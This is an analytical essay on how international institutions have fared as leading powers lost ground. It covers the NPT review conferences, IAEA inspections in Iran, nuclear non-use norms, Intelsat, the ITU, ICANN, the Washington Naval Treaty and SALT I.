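Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and on 22 May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. The immediate obstacle was paragraph 15 of the draft, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to a decision, so neither country had to block it in public.

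Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute, and concludes that these meetings should not focus on such disputes. The 2015 dispute was over a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons, promised twenty years earlier, and the 2022 dispute was over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

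But regional disputes are only part of the explanation. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. Elbahtimy, who was at the conference, writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that by the last day many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the weakened draft passed.

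Observers disagree about how much this matters. Some diplomats argued beforehand that the treaty works from day to day without a final document, and it is true that inspections and export rules do not depend on one. The treaty also survived the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005, which ended without agreement. Elbahtimy calls the diplomats' argument "self-soothing" and says that a treaty depends on its members' continued political support. Three conferences in a row had never failed before, so there is no precedent for the effect. For now the failures seem to be better evidence of discontent than of non-compliance, and no member has cited them as a reason to build a bomb. The next conference is due in 2031.

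### Inspectors in Iran

Iran is the more serious test because it affects the inspections themselves. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iran for a while. In November 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that they had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). They were working under procedures that Iran and the agency had agreed in Cairo in September. Iran cancelled those procedures on 20 November, the same day that the board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the text of a later agency report.

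A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since seen only the Bushehr power station, Grossi said in September (Dünya, *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*). That month the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

The biggest worry is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer. The IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where it is now. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attack, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location.

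In its report of 13 November 2026 the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. It suggested gradual steps for bringing inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The failure to verify does not prove diversion, but it means the agency cannot now do its main task in the country where governments most want it done. Verification still works elsewhere. In September Grossi announced that Syria's new government had helped settle questions left over from the Assad years.

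Iran has not left the treaty, though some of its legislators want it to. One bill, described in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, would have Iran leave and develop civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Its supporters say membership failed to protect Iran from attack by nuclear powers. This complaint has some merit, since both attackers had nuclear weapons and Israel has never joined the treaty. Supporters of the attacks would answer that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any civilian need. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of parliament were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, while the secretary of Iran's security council said Iran's policy was still not to build a weapon.

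### Why have so few states built a bomb?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the two superpowers acted rather like firms in a cartel. Each wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small, and each could restrain its own allies more confidently if the other did the same. This explains cooperation that Cold War rivalry alone does not. The United States gave up its planned NATO nuclear fleet to get a treaty with the Soviet Union. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about a South African nuclear test site, and Western governments pressed South Africa into abandoning the test.

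If the theory is right, the system should weaken when the great powers stop cooperating, and there are signs of this over Iran. When the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Russia and China voted in favour. In September 2026 they voted against, with Niger, while 23 members of the 35-member board voted for referral, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. In a later joint statement with Iran, they said inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats stopped. (The statement appears in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Both outlets belong to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, but Iran's backers have no obvious reason to invent votes or statements of this kind.)

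Russia and China object to American and Israeli force against Iran, but they may still not want Iran to have a bomb. They are no longer willing to join in putting pressure on Iran, which was how the cartel enforced its rules.

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that decades of American effort persuaded states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, extend it and accept stricter inspections. Countries closely tied to the American-led order joined quickly and with little effort from Washington, while others needed rewards or threats. She expects trouble as American influence declines, because China has shown little interest in taking over this work.

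The enrichment market partly tests Gibbons's argument. The United States lost its fuel monopoly in the 1970s, yet treaty membership grew from 91 states in 1975 to nearly every state, so American leverage over fuel was not essential to the treaty's growth. Gibbons can reply that Washington had other tools, above all its alliances, and the South Korean case supports her. American pressure was less successful with countries that did not depend on the United States, and less consistent when Washington had other priorities. In the 1980s, Washington kept giving Pakistan aid despite good evidence of a bomb programme, because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

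Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, gives more weight to states' own choices, arguing that most compared the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb. This must be right for most of the treaty's members, which never had a programme or a plausible reason to start one. It may also be right for Sweden, which had the industry, an advanced programme and no formal ally, but gave up on a bomb in the 1960s after a long domestic argument. The treaty helped such countries mainly by reassuring them that their neighbours had made the same choice. Regional treaties offered similar reassurance, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have signed the one that bans nuclear weapons there.

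Lack of interest is less convincing as an independent explanation for why American allies have not built a bomb, because American protection is part of the reason they could do without one. In recent polls, about seven in ten South Koreans have favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons. If American protection became doubtful, the South Korean government might want them too, for the first time since the 1970s.

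Few countries have built nuclear weapons because most never wanted them, and most of the capable governments that were tempted stopped under pressure. The treaty's survival is therefore less impressive than its membership suggests, but a general collapse is also less likely, since most members would have no reason to build a bomb even if enforcement failed. The danger lies mainly in perhaps a dozen countries that have both the industry to build one and a neighbour they fear.

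### The norm against using the bomb

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but it cannot explain why the United States did not use them against enemies that had few or none. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as morally different from other weapons, and so did not treat using them as an ordinary military choice. Her main evidence is what American officials said to one another about Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

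The American government did not create the norm against using nuclear weapons, and for a time it tried to get rid of it. In 1953 Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, because public revulsion made it harder to rely on the American lead. This is good evidence that the norm was real, since it shows that they felt constrained by it. The norm grew through protests against fallout, the United Nations and the example of each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike.

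Critics think "taboo" is too strong a word. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describes a tradition that rests partly on reputation and self-interest, and that a government might break in an emergency. Governments often had practical reasons for restraint as well. In 1966 a group of physicists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would do little good in Vietnam, which had few concentrated targets, and might invite attacks on American bases.

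Surveys also suggest that the public is less averse to using nuclear weapons than the theory implies. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians, if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

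Tannenwald answers that presidents and their advisers decide on nuclear use, and that a taboo can hold among them even if the public would accept a strike. This is fair, although leaders who know that voters would forgive them have one less constraint. The surveys make it hard to believe in a taboo so deep that people will not weigh costs and benefits, but they are compatible with a weaker norm that discourages using the bomb while the final decision still depends on circumstances.

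Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine have tested that weaker norm. In the autumn of 2022, as Russian forces retreated, American officials took the risk of a nuclear strike seriously and warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences. China and India, which had both declined to condemn the invasion, also spoke out against nuclear use, and neither was acting under American pressure. Nobody can tell how much their objections mattered compared with the American warning, or whether Russia came close to using a nuclear weapon.

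## What became of communications institutions when the leading country lost ground?

Communications agreements should survive a shift of power more easily than arms limits do, because a state that leaves one risks cutting itself off from the others. Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide satellite network, adjusted to a shrinking American share for almost thirty years, but its members then turned it into a private company.

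### Sharing a lead

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and in 1964 American investors put $200 million, the expected cost of the whole system, into Comsat, the company Congress had created for the purpose. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three main reasons why Washington shared the project through the Intelsat consortium. It wanted a quick win in the space race and to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. Even if it had built the network alone, the United States would have needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory.

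European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted interim terms, signed in Washington on 20 August 1964, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership of the satellites and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American figure. Comsat, which also managed the system, received 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought puts Comsat's quota at 60.1 per cent, but the treaty lists 61.0, and its quotas total exactly 100.)

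Newcomers could take no more than 17 per cent between them, so Comsat's quota could not fall below about 50.6 per cent as they joined. Comsat could therefore block any decision, but it could not pass everything it wanted alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 percentage points of votes on top of Comsat's own, and at first no coalition could supply them without a European member. For certain decisions about the early satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members were still deadlocked after sixty days. Australia, Canada and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so Comsat could then meet the requirement without European support.

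The Europeans also got a promise to renegotiate. The members' committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. Meanwhile, members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. When bids were equally good, the managers tried to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas. A country behind in satellites could accept a small vote for a few years if it expected to learn the technology and bargain again later.

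### A share that moved with use

The conference opened in February 1969. Intelsat achieved global coverage that year, in time to carry pictures of the moon landing. The permanent agreements took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than planned.

The United States could have blocked the new terms. According to a note in the United Nations' edition of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), they needed approval from two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the quotas. Comsat, which represented the United States, held more than half. The interim agreement had no expiry date, so Washington could have kept its majority by refusing every alternative. But any member could leave at three months' notice, and a worldwide telephone network was worth little to Americans if other countries weren't in it. That probably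 made the promise to renegotiate easier to keep.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971) based each member's share on its actual use. Every 1 March, Intelsat calculated the shares by dividing the average daily charges each member had paid over the previous six months by the total for all members. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, and the other governors split any excess equally.

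In this invented example, Comsat's use doubles while everyone else's grows eightfold:

| | Comsat's daily charges | Other members' daily charges | Comsat's ownership | Comsat's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% | 40% |
| Some years later | $75,000 | $150,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Later still | $100,000 | $400,000 | 20% | 20% |

At the start, the cap reduces Comsat's share of the votes by ten percentage points. If there are twenty other governors, each gains half a point. By the second row, Comsat is using the satellites more but owns less of them, because other members' traffic has grown faster. The members whose shares have risen pay Comsat for the ownership it gives up. If the system is then worth $600 million, Comsat receives $100 million for the fall from 50 to 33.3 per cent. Under this formula, the leader received compensation as its influence shrank,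 and the members did not have to renegotiate each time traffic shifted.

Comsat's actual share also fell. The company was still the largest owner in the mid-1990s, but it held only 19 per cent, according to the GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

Comsat lost its veto even before its share fell that far. When the board could not agree unanimously, a proposal could pass with the support of either four or more governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 per cent of the votes, Comsat could block the first route alone, but it needed three allies to block the second. Its contract to manage the system ended in 1979, and an international staff took over.

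The United States also had control over launches, because for most of the 1970s Western Europe had no rocket that could launch communications satellites. In 1974 it launched the French and German satellite Symphonie only on the condition that its owners not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. The condition protected Intelsat for a while but strengthened the French argument for a European rocket. That rocket, Ariane, first flew in December 1979 and launched a satellite for Intelsat in October 1983.

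### Rivals, cables and a sale

The Intelsat treaty discouraged rival international systems without banning them. A member planning one had to consult Intelsat to avoid "significant economic harm" to the shared system, but Intelsat could only make a recommendation. Domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Middle East followed in the 1980s.

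The United States then became the main advocate of competition. In 1984 President Reagan decided to allow American companies to run their own international satellites. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) describes how American regulators first kept these companies out of the public telephone network to protect Intelsat, then gradually relaxed the limits. By 1996 one company had four satellites and nearly worldwide coverage. The companies complained that many of Intelsat's owners were also the authorities that decided whether rivals could operate in their countries.

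Intelsat lost its telephone business mainly to cables. A call by satellite has a noticeable delay, because the signal travels about 36,000 kilometres up and the same distance down. Fibre-optic cables avoid this delay, and they reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996.

Cables also undermined Intelsat's pricing. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service, whether they were calling across the Atlantic or to a small island. On busy routes Intelsat had to cut its rates to compete with cables, and the rule required it to make the same cuts where it had no competitor. Forethought argues that rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement largely because of this, and because of the end of the Cold War, which had been an important reason for American support.

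Intelsat's members still disagreed about what to keep, though in 1996 a State Department official told the GAO that virtually all of them wanted some intergovernmental body to guarantee service. They agreed to split the organisation. On 18 July 2001 the satellites and the business passed to a private company, and a small treaty organisation called ITSO remained to check that the company kept serving every region without discrimination. Private investors bought the company in 2005, and it went through bankruptcy between 2020 and 2022. The Luxembourg operator SES completed its purchase of the company on 17 July 2025, according to SES's *Full Year 2025 Results*.

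### Did Intelsat survive?

Intelsat counts as an institution that outlasted a lead. When its members founded it, the United States led in satellites, rockets and money. The US lead in rockets and in Intelsat's own traffic later shrank, but the consortium continued to operate, under renegotiated rules from 1973 until the late 1990s.

Intelsat's fate after 2001 is harder to classify, but on balance the institution ended that year and left a small successor, ITSO, with part of its job. The company is still in business within SES, but only ITSO, which has about 150 member states, is a set of rules between states. In June 2026 ITSO (2026) still had SES's merger announcement on its website, which is evidence that the office exists but not that it has much influence over a company it doesn't own. The best argument that the institution survived is that ITSO still pursues the aim in the treaty's preamble,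 satellite service for all parts of the world. However, the 1971 agreement defined Intelsat's main purpose as building and operating the satellites, and no intergovernmental body does that work now.

American decline did not cause Intelsat's privatisation in 2001. The United States, which had founded Intelsat, was then as powerful relative to its rivals as it had ever been, and it had pressed for privatisation, including through an act of Congress in 2000 that set deadlines. Intelsat had already lasted while the United States was losing its majority.

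### The telegraph union and Britain's cables

Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 because, according to Röhrlich, the new technology required cross-border agreements. Before such agreements, clerks at some borders had to write messages out and hand them to the next country's office. France hosted the conference, but no state dominated the union. Britain, soon to lead in undersea cables, was absent because private companies ran its telegraphs. It joined in 1871, after its government bought them.

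The union had no leading founder, so unlike Intelsat it never faced the loss of a founder's lead. But it shows how a communications institution can manage without a leading country. Its members agreed on codes, procedures and charges, and revised them at regular conferences. In 1932 they combined the telegraph and radio treaties and renamed the body the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It joined the United Nations system after the Second World War, and now has 194 member states and coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Each state has one vote and chooses how much to contribute.

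The ITU has done less well when its members disagree. Governments revised its telecommunications treaty at a conference in Dubai in 2012, and many Western states feared the new text would encourage state control of the internet. Eighty-nine states signed it there, while 55, including the United States and most of Europe, did not. The disagreement did not interrupt telephone calls or the allocation of frequencies.

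Britain's cable lead was far too large for the telegraph union to balance. In 1892 British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea cable. A blog post by aashishreddy argues that Britain governed this network through routing, prices and censorship instead of formal treaties, which made its power flexible and easy to deny. The main cable treaty of the period, signed in 1884, fits that argument because it punished people who damaged cables in peacetime but left states at war free to act as they liked.

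Britain used that freedom in August 1914, when it cut Germany's cables within a day of declaring war. Germany then had to send many of its messages over routes the British could monitor. In January 1917 Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico in a telegram that travelled on an American diplomatic line through Britain, where codebreakers intercepted it.

Britain's power over the cable network gave other countries a reason to find alternatives. Germany opened its own Atlantic cable in 1900 and supported wireless research. Britain's share of the world's cable fell to about half by 1923. Later in the 1920s, cheap shortwave radio took so much traffic that the cable companies had to merge with the British wireless business. Little of Britain's control outlasted its lead, because that control depended on owning the best routes and other states had never agreed to it. The 1884 cable treaty is still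 in force, but it gives Britain no special position.

### Marconi and his rivals

Around 1900, Guglielmo Marconi's British company led the ship radio industry. It leased its sets with trained operators and told the operators not to exchange messages with users of rival equipment except in emergencies. A shipowner who wanted to reach the largest network therefore had to choose Marconi.

Germany, whose own manufacturers were shut out, called a conference in Berlin in 1903 to end Marconi's refusal to exchange messages with ships using other companies' equipment. Britain and Italy, which both had agreements with Marconi, resisted. At a second Berlin conference in 1906, 27 states signed a convention that required coastal stations to exchange messages with any ship, whatever equipment it carried. A separate agreement, which Britain and Italy did not sign, applied the same rule between ships. In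 July 1912, three months after the *Titanic* sank, a conference in London extended the main convention's rule to messages between ships.

The countries that were behind in radio wrote this rule, and Britain accepted it while Marconi's company was still ahead. This was possible because Marconi did not control everything his customers needed. British ships used foreign ports, where foreign governments licensed the radio stations, and those stations could also refuse to exchange messages with Marconi's. Britain's Post Office also had its own reasons to dislike a private monopoly.

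Marconi lost a commercial advantage, but his customers could now reach more stations. The 1906 convention later became part of the ITU's radio rules, so the obligation to communicate with stations using other manufacturers' equipment outlasted Marconi's dominance. The obligation also became easier to keep, because once every station could communicate with every other, manufacturers had little to gain by restricting contact again.

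### ICANN after American oversight

ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates internet names and numbers, so that the same address leads to the same place everywhere. Governments only advise its board, through a committee, and the board can reject even their unanimous advice if 60 per cent of its members vote to do so.

The US government helped set up ICANN in 1998 and kept a contract with it under which American officials checked each change to the internet's root, the master list of endings such as .com and .fr. Other governments objected to this for years. In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the US government announced that it would let the contract end, provided that no other government or intergovernmental body took over its role. Four American states sued to prevent this and lost, and the contract expired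 on 1 October 2016.

The most visible test since then came in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domain, .ru, after the invasion. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. The refusal probably reassured governments that feared an American-based body would disconnect them. But ICANN is still subject to American courts and sanctions law, so the United States, its founder, has kept some power over it.

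In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed a review of twenty years of internet policy. The Assembly again endorsed including companies, technical experts and civil society groups alongside governments, and it made the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion meeting, permanent. It did not transfer ICANN's work to the ITU or any other UN body, although Russia and China have long wanted governments to have more control.

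ICANN is at most a weak example of an institution outlasting a lead, because the United States gave up its oversight of ICANN while American companies still dominated much of the internet. It did so partly to head off demands for governments to take control. The case is better evidence that a leader can give up formal control early without the system breaking apart.

### What differed

| Institution | Leader at the start | Did votes follow use? | Who paid | Result |
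|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | United States | Roughly, from 1973 | Members, in proportion to use | Rules renegotiated in 1973; private company since 2001 |
| Telegraph union, now the ITU | None | No, one vote per state | Members, at a level each chooses | Working under revised rules |
| 1906 radiotelegraph convention | Marconi's company | No, though empires had extra votes for colonies | Station owners, plus a small shared office | Part of the ITU's rules |
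| ICANN | United States | No | Mainly the domain-name industry, through fees | Working without American contract oversight |

Users in all four cases gained from staying connected, but they did not always need the institution for that. A telephone company could move its calls from Intelsat's satellites to a cable, and its customers could still reach the same people. But a country that invented its own radio procedures or its own master list of internet names would cut itself off from others. The benefit of staying connected therefore did much more to preserve shared standards than shared satellites.

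Adjustable shares let Comsat's stake in Intelsat fall from 61 to 19 per cent as the US lead narrowed, without a crisis at each step, but they could do nothing about traffic that left the system altogether. The ITU and ICANN have lasted without adjustable shares, which suggests that such shares matter mainly where members own something expensive together and must decide who pays for it.

Cost may have mattered more than votes. The 1971 agreement allowed Intelsat's members to invest $500 million in the system, with provision for more, and its uniform charges meant that revenue from busy routes subsidized quiet ones. Once cables offered the busiest users a cheaper service, those users had a reason to stop subsidizing the quiet routes. The ITU and ICANN mostly pay for staff, computers and meetings, so a dissatisfied member would save little by leaving.

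## What became of agreements that fixed force ratios or held a rival back?

Intelsat could survive a smaller American share because its shares changed with traffic, but arms agreements have usually fixed the numbers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the relative size of five battle fleets until the end of 1936, and a country that wanted a larger share had to persuade the others to agree or leave the treaty.

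### Five, five and three

After the First World War Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States could outbuild anyone. Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history, and Japan's parliament had voted for sixteen new battleships and battlecruisers. According to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, President Warren Harding planned to begin the conference he called in November 1921 with friendly persuasion, and to threaten a naval arms race if that failed. His Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks by naming the ships each navy should scrap.

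The treaty limited aircraft carriers and "capital ships", meaning other warships of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. The capital ships were mainly successors of *Dreadnought*. The tonnages come from the official text, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the American limit |
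|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start a new capital ship for ten years. The treaty provided no inspectors, but each government had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement and how large the ship would be. That was probably enough, because capital ships took years to build and were built in full view.

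The United States gained naval equality with Britain without having to build the ships for it, and Britain avoided a shipbuilding race it could not afford. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage because its planners doubted that they could win a battle in the Pacific with less. It accepted 60 per cent after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. An American fleet would then have to cross the ocean and fight without a good base nearby. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet.

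Japan did well for its size. An online encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, estimates that when the talks began Japan had 55 per cent of the American capital ships but only 18 per cent of the American GDP. (The article is a weak source, but the GDP figure would have to be badly wrong to change the point.)

### How fast a ratio can go out of date

A fixed ratio becomes harder to keep if the weaker side grows faster. Suppose the weaker side starts with 60 per cent of the stronger side's shipbuilding capacity, and its capacity grows by 8 per cent a year while the stronger side's grows by 2 per cent. The ratio of its capacity to the stronger side's then rises by a factor of 1.08/1.02 each year, so it reaches parity after ln(1/0.6) ÷ ln(1.08/1.02) years, which is about nine.

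| Year | Stronger side's capacity | Weaker side's capacity | Weaker as a share of stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 5 | 110 | 88 | 80% |
| 9 | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| 14 | 132 | 176 | 134% |

By year 14 the weaker side could build a third more than its rival, but the treaty would still limit it to 60 per cent as much. If the weaker side instead grew at 4 per cent a year and its rival at 2, it would take twenty-six years to reach parity, and a treaty of the Washington type would expire long before then.

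Japan, by contrast, left the treaty while its economy was still much smaller than the American one, so its reasons must have been mostly political.

### Why Japan left

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building them. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to end this competition, but one in London in 1930 had more success. Japan was allowed 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, though only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The United States also agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers slowly, which would raise Japan's ratio in that class for at least a few years, to 72.2 per cent in 1935.

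The compromise satisfied Japan's government but infuriated much of its navy. An ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi later died. Admirals who opposed any ratio gradually removed the treaty's supporters from influential posts. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and walked out of the League of Nations in 1933.

*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (Hull, 1934) announced on 29 December 1934 that Japan had given the two years' notice the treaty required. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said his government wanted to end "the ratio system" altogether. At a last conference in London, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy.

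The American delegate, Norman Davis, refused Japan's demand for naval parity. "Equal armaments do not insure equal security", he argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, because the United States and Britain had distant possessions to defend, while Japan could concentrate its ships near home. He offered equal percentage cuts, which would have preserved the ratio. The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936, and the treaty ended that December.

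Davis was right about geography, but his argument also meant that Japan could never earn parity, whatever it built or produced. Dingman points out that years of bargaining had turned tonnage into a measure of national status, which made a permanent 60 per cent ratio humiliating. He also thinks the economics had changed, because governments that saw warships as waste in the 1920s had found by the mid-1930s that spending on them could revive an economy.

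The timing suggests another reason Japan left the treaty. Japan had built up to its limits and the United States had not, so in the early 1930s the Japanese fleet was about 80 per cent as large as the American one. In 1934 Congress authorised more than a hundred new ships over eight years, which would push Japan back towards 60 per cent if it stayed in the treaty. Leaving did not help, because it freed the much richer United States to build even more.

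### SALT I and the warheads it left out

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) by signing a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) gives the Soviet ceilings as 1,607 missiles on land and 740 in submarines, against 1,054 and 656 for the United States.

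President Nixon could accept the lower number of missiles because the agreement limited missiles but not warheads. American missiles were starting to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs). Assuming the Soviet Union had no MIRVs, Nixon's aide Alexander Haig calculated that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones 3,700.

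Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned in 1969 that when an agreement leaves some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, and one official calculated that 400 such missiles could then fire 3,200 warheads at the American missile force. Smith proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences, but Nixon did not let him make the offer.

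Congress wanted a MIRV ban, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one it expected Moscow to refuse. The American version banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and required inspections on Soviet soil. It would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing MIRVs while letting the United States, whose tests were well advanced, stockpile them. The Soviet counter-offer banned production and deployment but allowed testing, with no inspections, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. According to the Soviet ambassador's memoirs, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, joked to him that it was clever to suggest banning something only the other side had.

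The American lead in MIRVs lasted four or five years. The Soviet Union began testing them in the summer of 1973, started deploying them in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Because its missiles were larger, it could eventually fit more warheads on them. American officials had expected critics to point this out. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) list the complaint that the Soviets "can catch up to us in MIRV", while the agreement barred the United States from catching up in launchers.

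In May 1973, with the Soviet programme under way, Kissinger tried to repair the omission by proposing that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, refused, and Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that it embarrassed him. In October 1974 a White House paper in the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 10/18/1974* (1974) warned that equal numbers alone could produce a "massive technological arms race" in whatever an agreement did not limit. The next month Brezhnev and President Ford agreed to limit each side to 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs.

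In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Five years later he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. In his 1983 Time essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he concluded that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach". MIRVs put several warheads on each missile, so an attacker could destroy more missiles than it fired, and equal numbers of missiles no longer made a surprise attack pointless.

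Kissinger's regret was only partial. He also wrote that MIRVs had been the only new offensive programme with funding while the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, and that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma* he blamed the growth of Soviet MIRVs on the failure to reach a later agreement. He probably had not overlooked the problem, because in July 1970 he sent Nixon a memorandum explaining how Soviet MIRVs would threaten American missiles.

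A ban might have failed anyway. Kieninger thinks there was enough common ground for a broader agreement, but concedes nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's proposal. Several of Kissinger's scientific advisers believed the United States could have monitored a ban without inspectors, because missiles need flight tests, which are hard to hide.

### The treaty that the stronger side left

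The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other half of SALT I, lasted almost thirty years. It allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, one around the capital and one around a missile field. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one in North Dakota and closed it in 1976, after a few months of operation, because it was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack.

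That experience helps explain why the ABM Treaty was easy to keep. Each side was giving up missile defences that did not work well, and neither wanted the other to try building them. There were still serious disputes. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, as it admitted in 1989, and the Reagan administration reinterpreted the text to allow its planned defences in space.

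By the late 1990s the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States was far richer than Russia. Washington wanted a limited missile defence against countries such as North Korea and asked Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow it. Russia refused, fearing that a small system would grow. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002.

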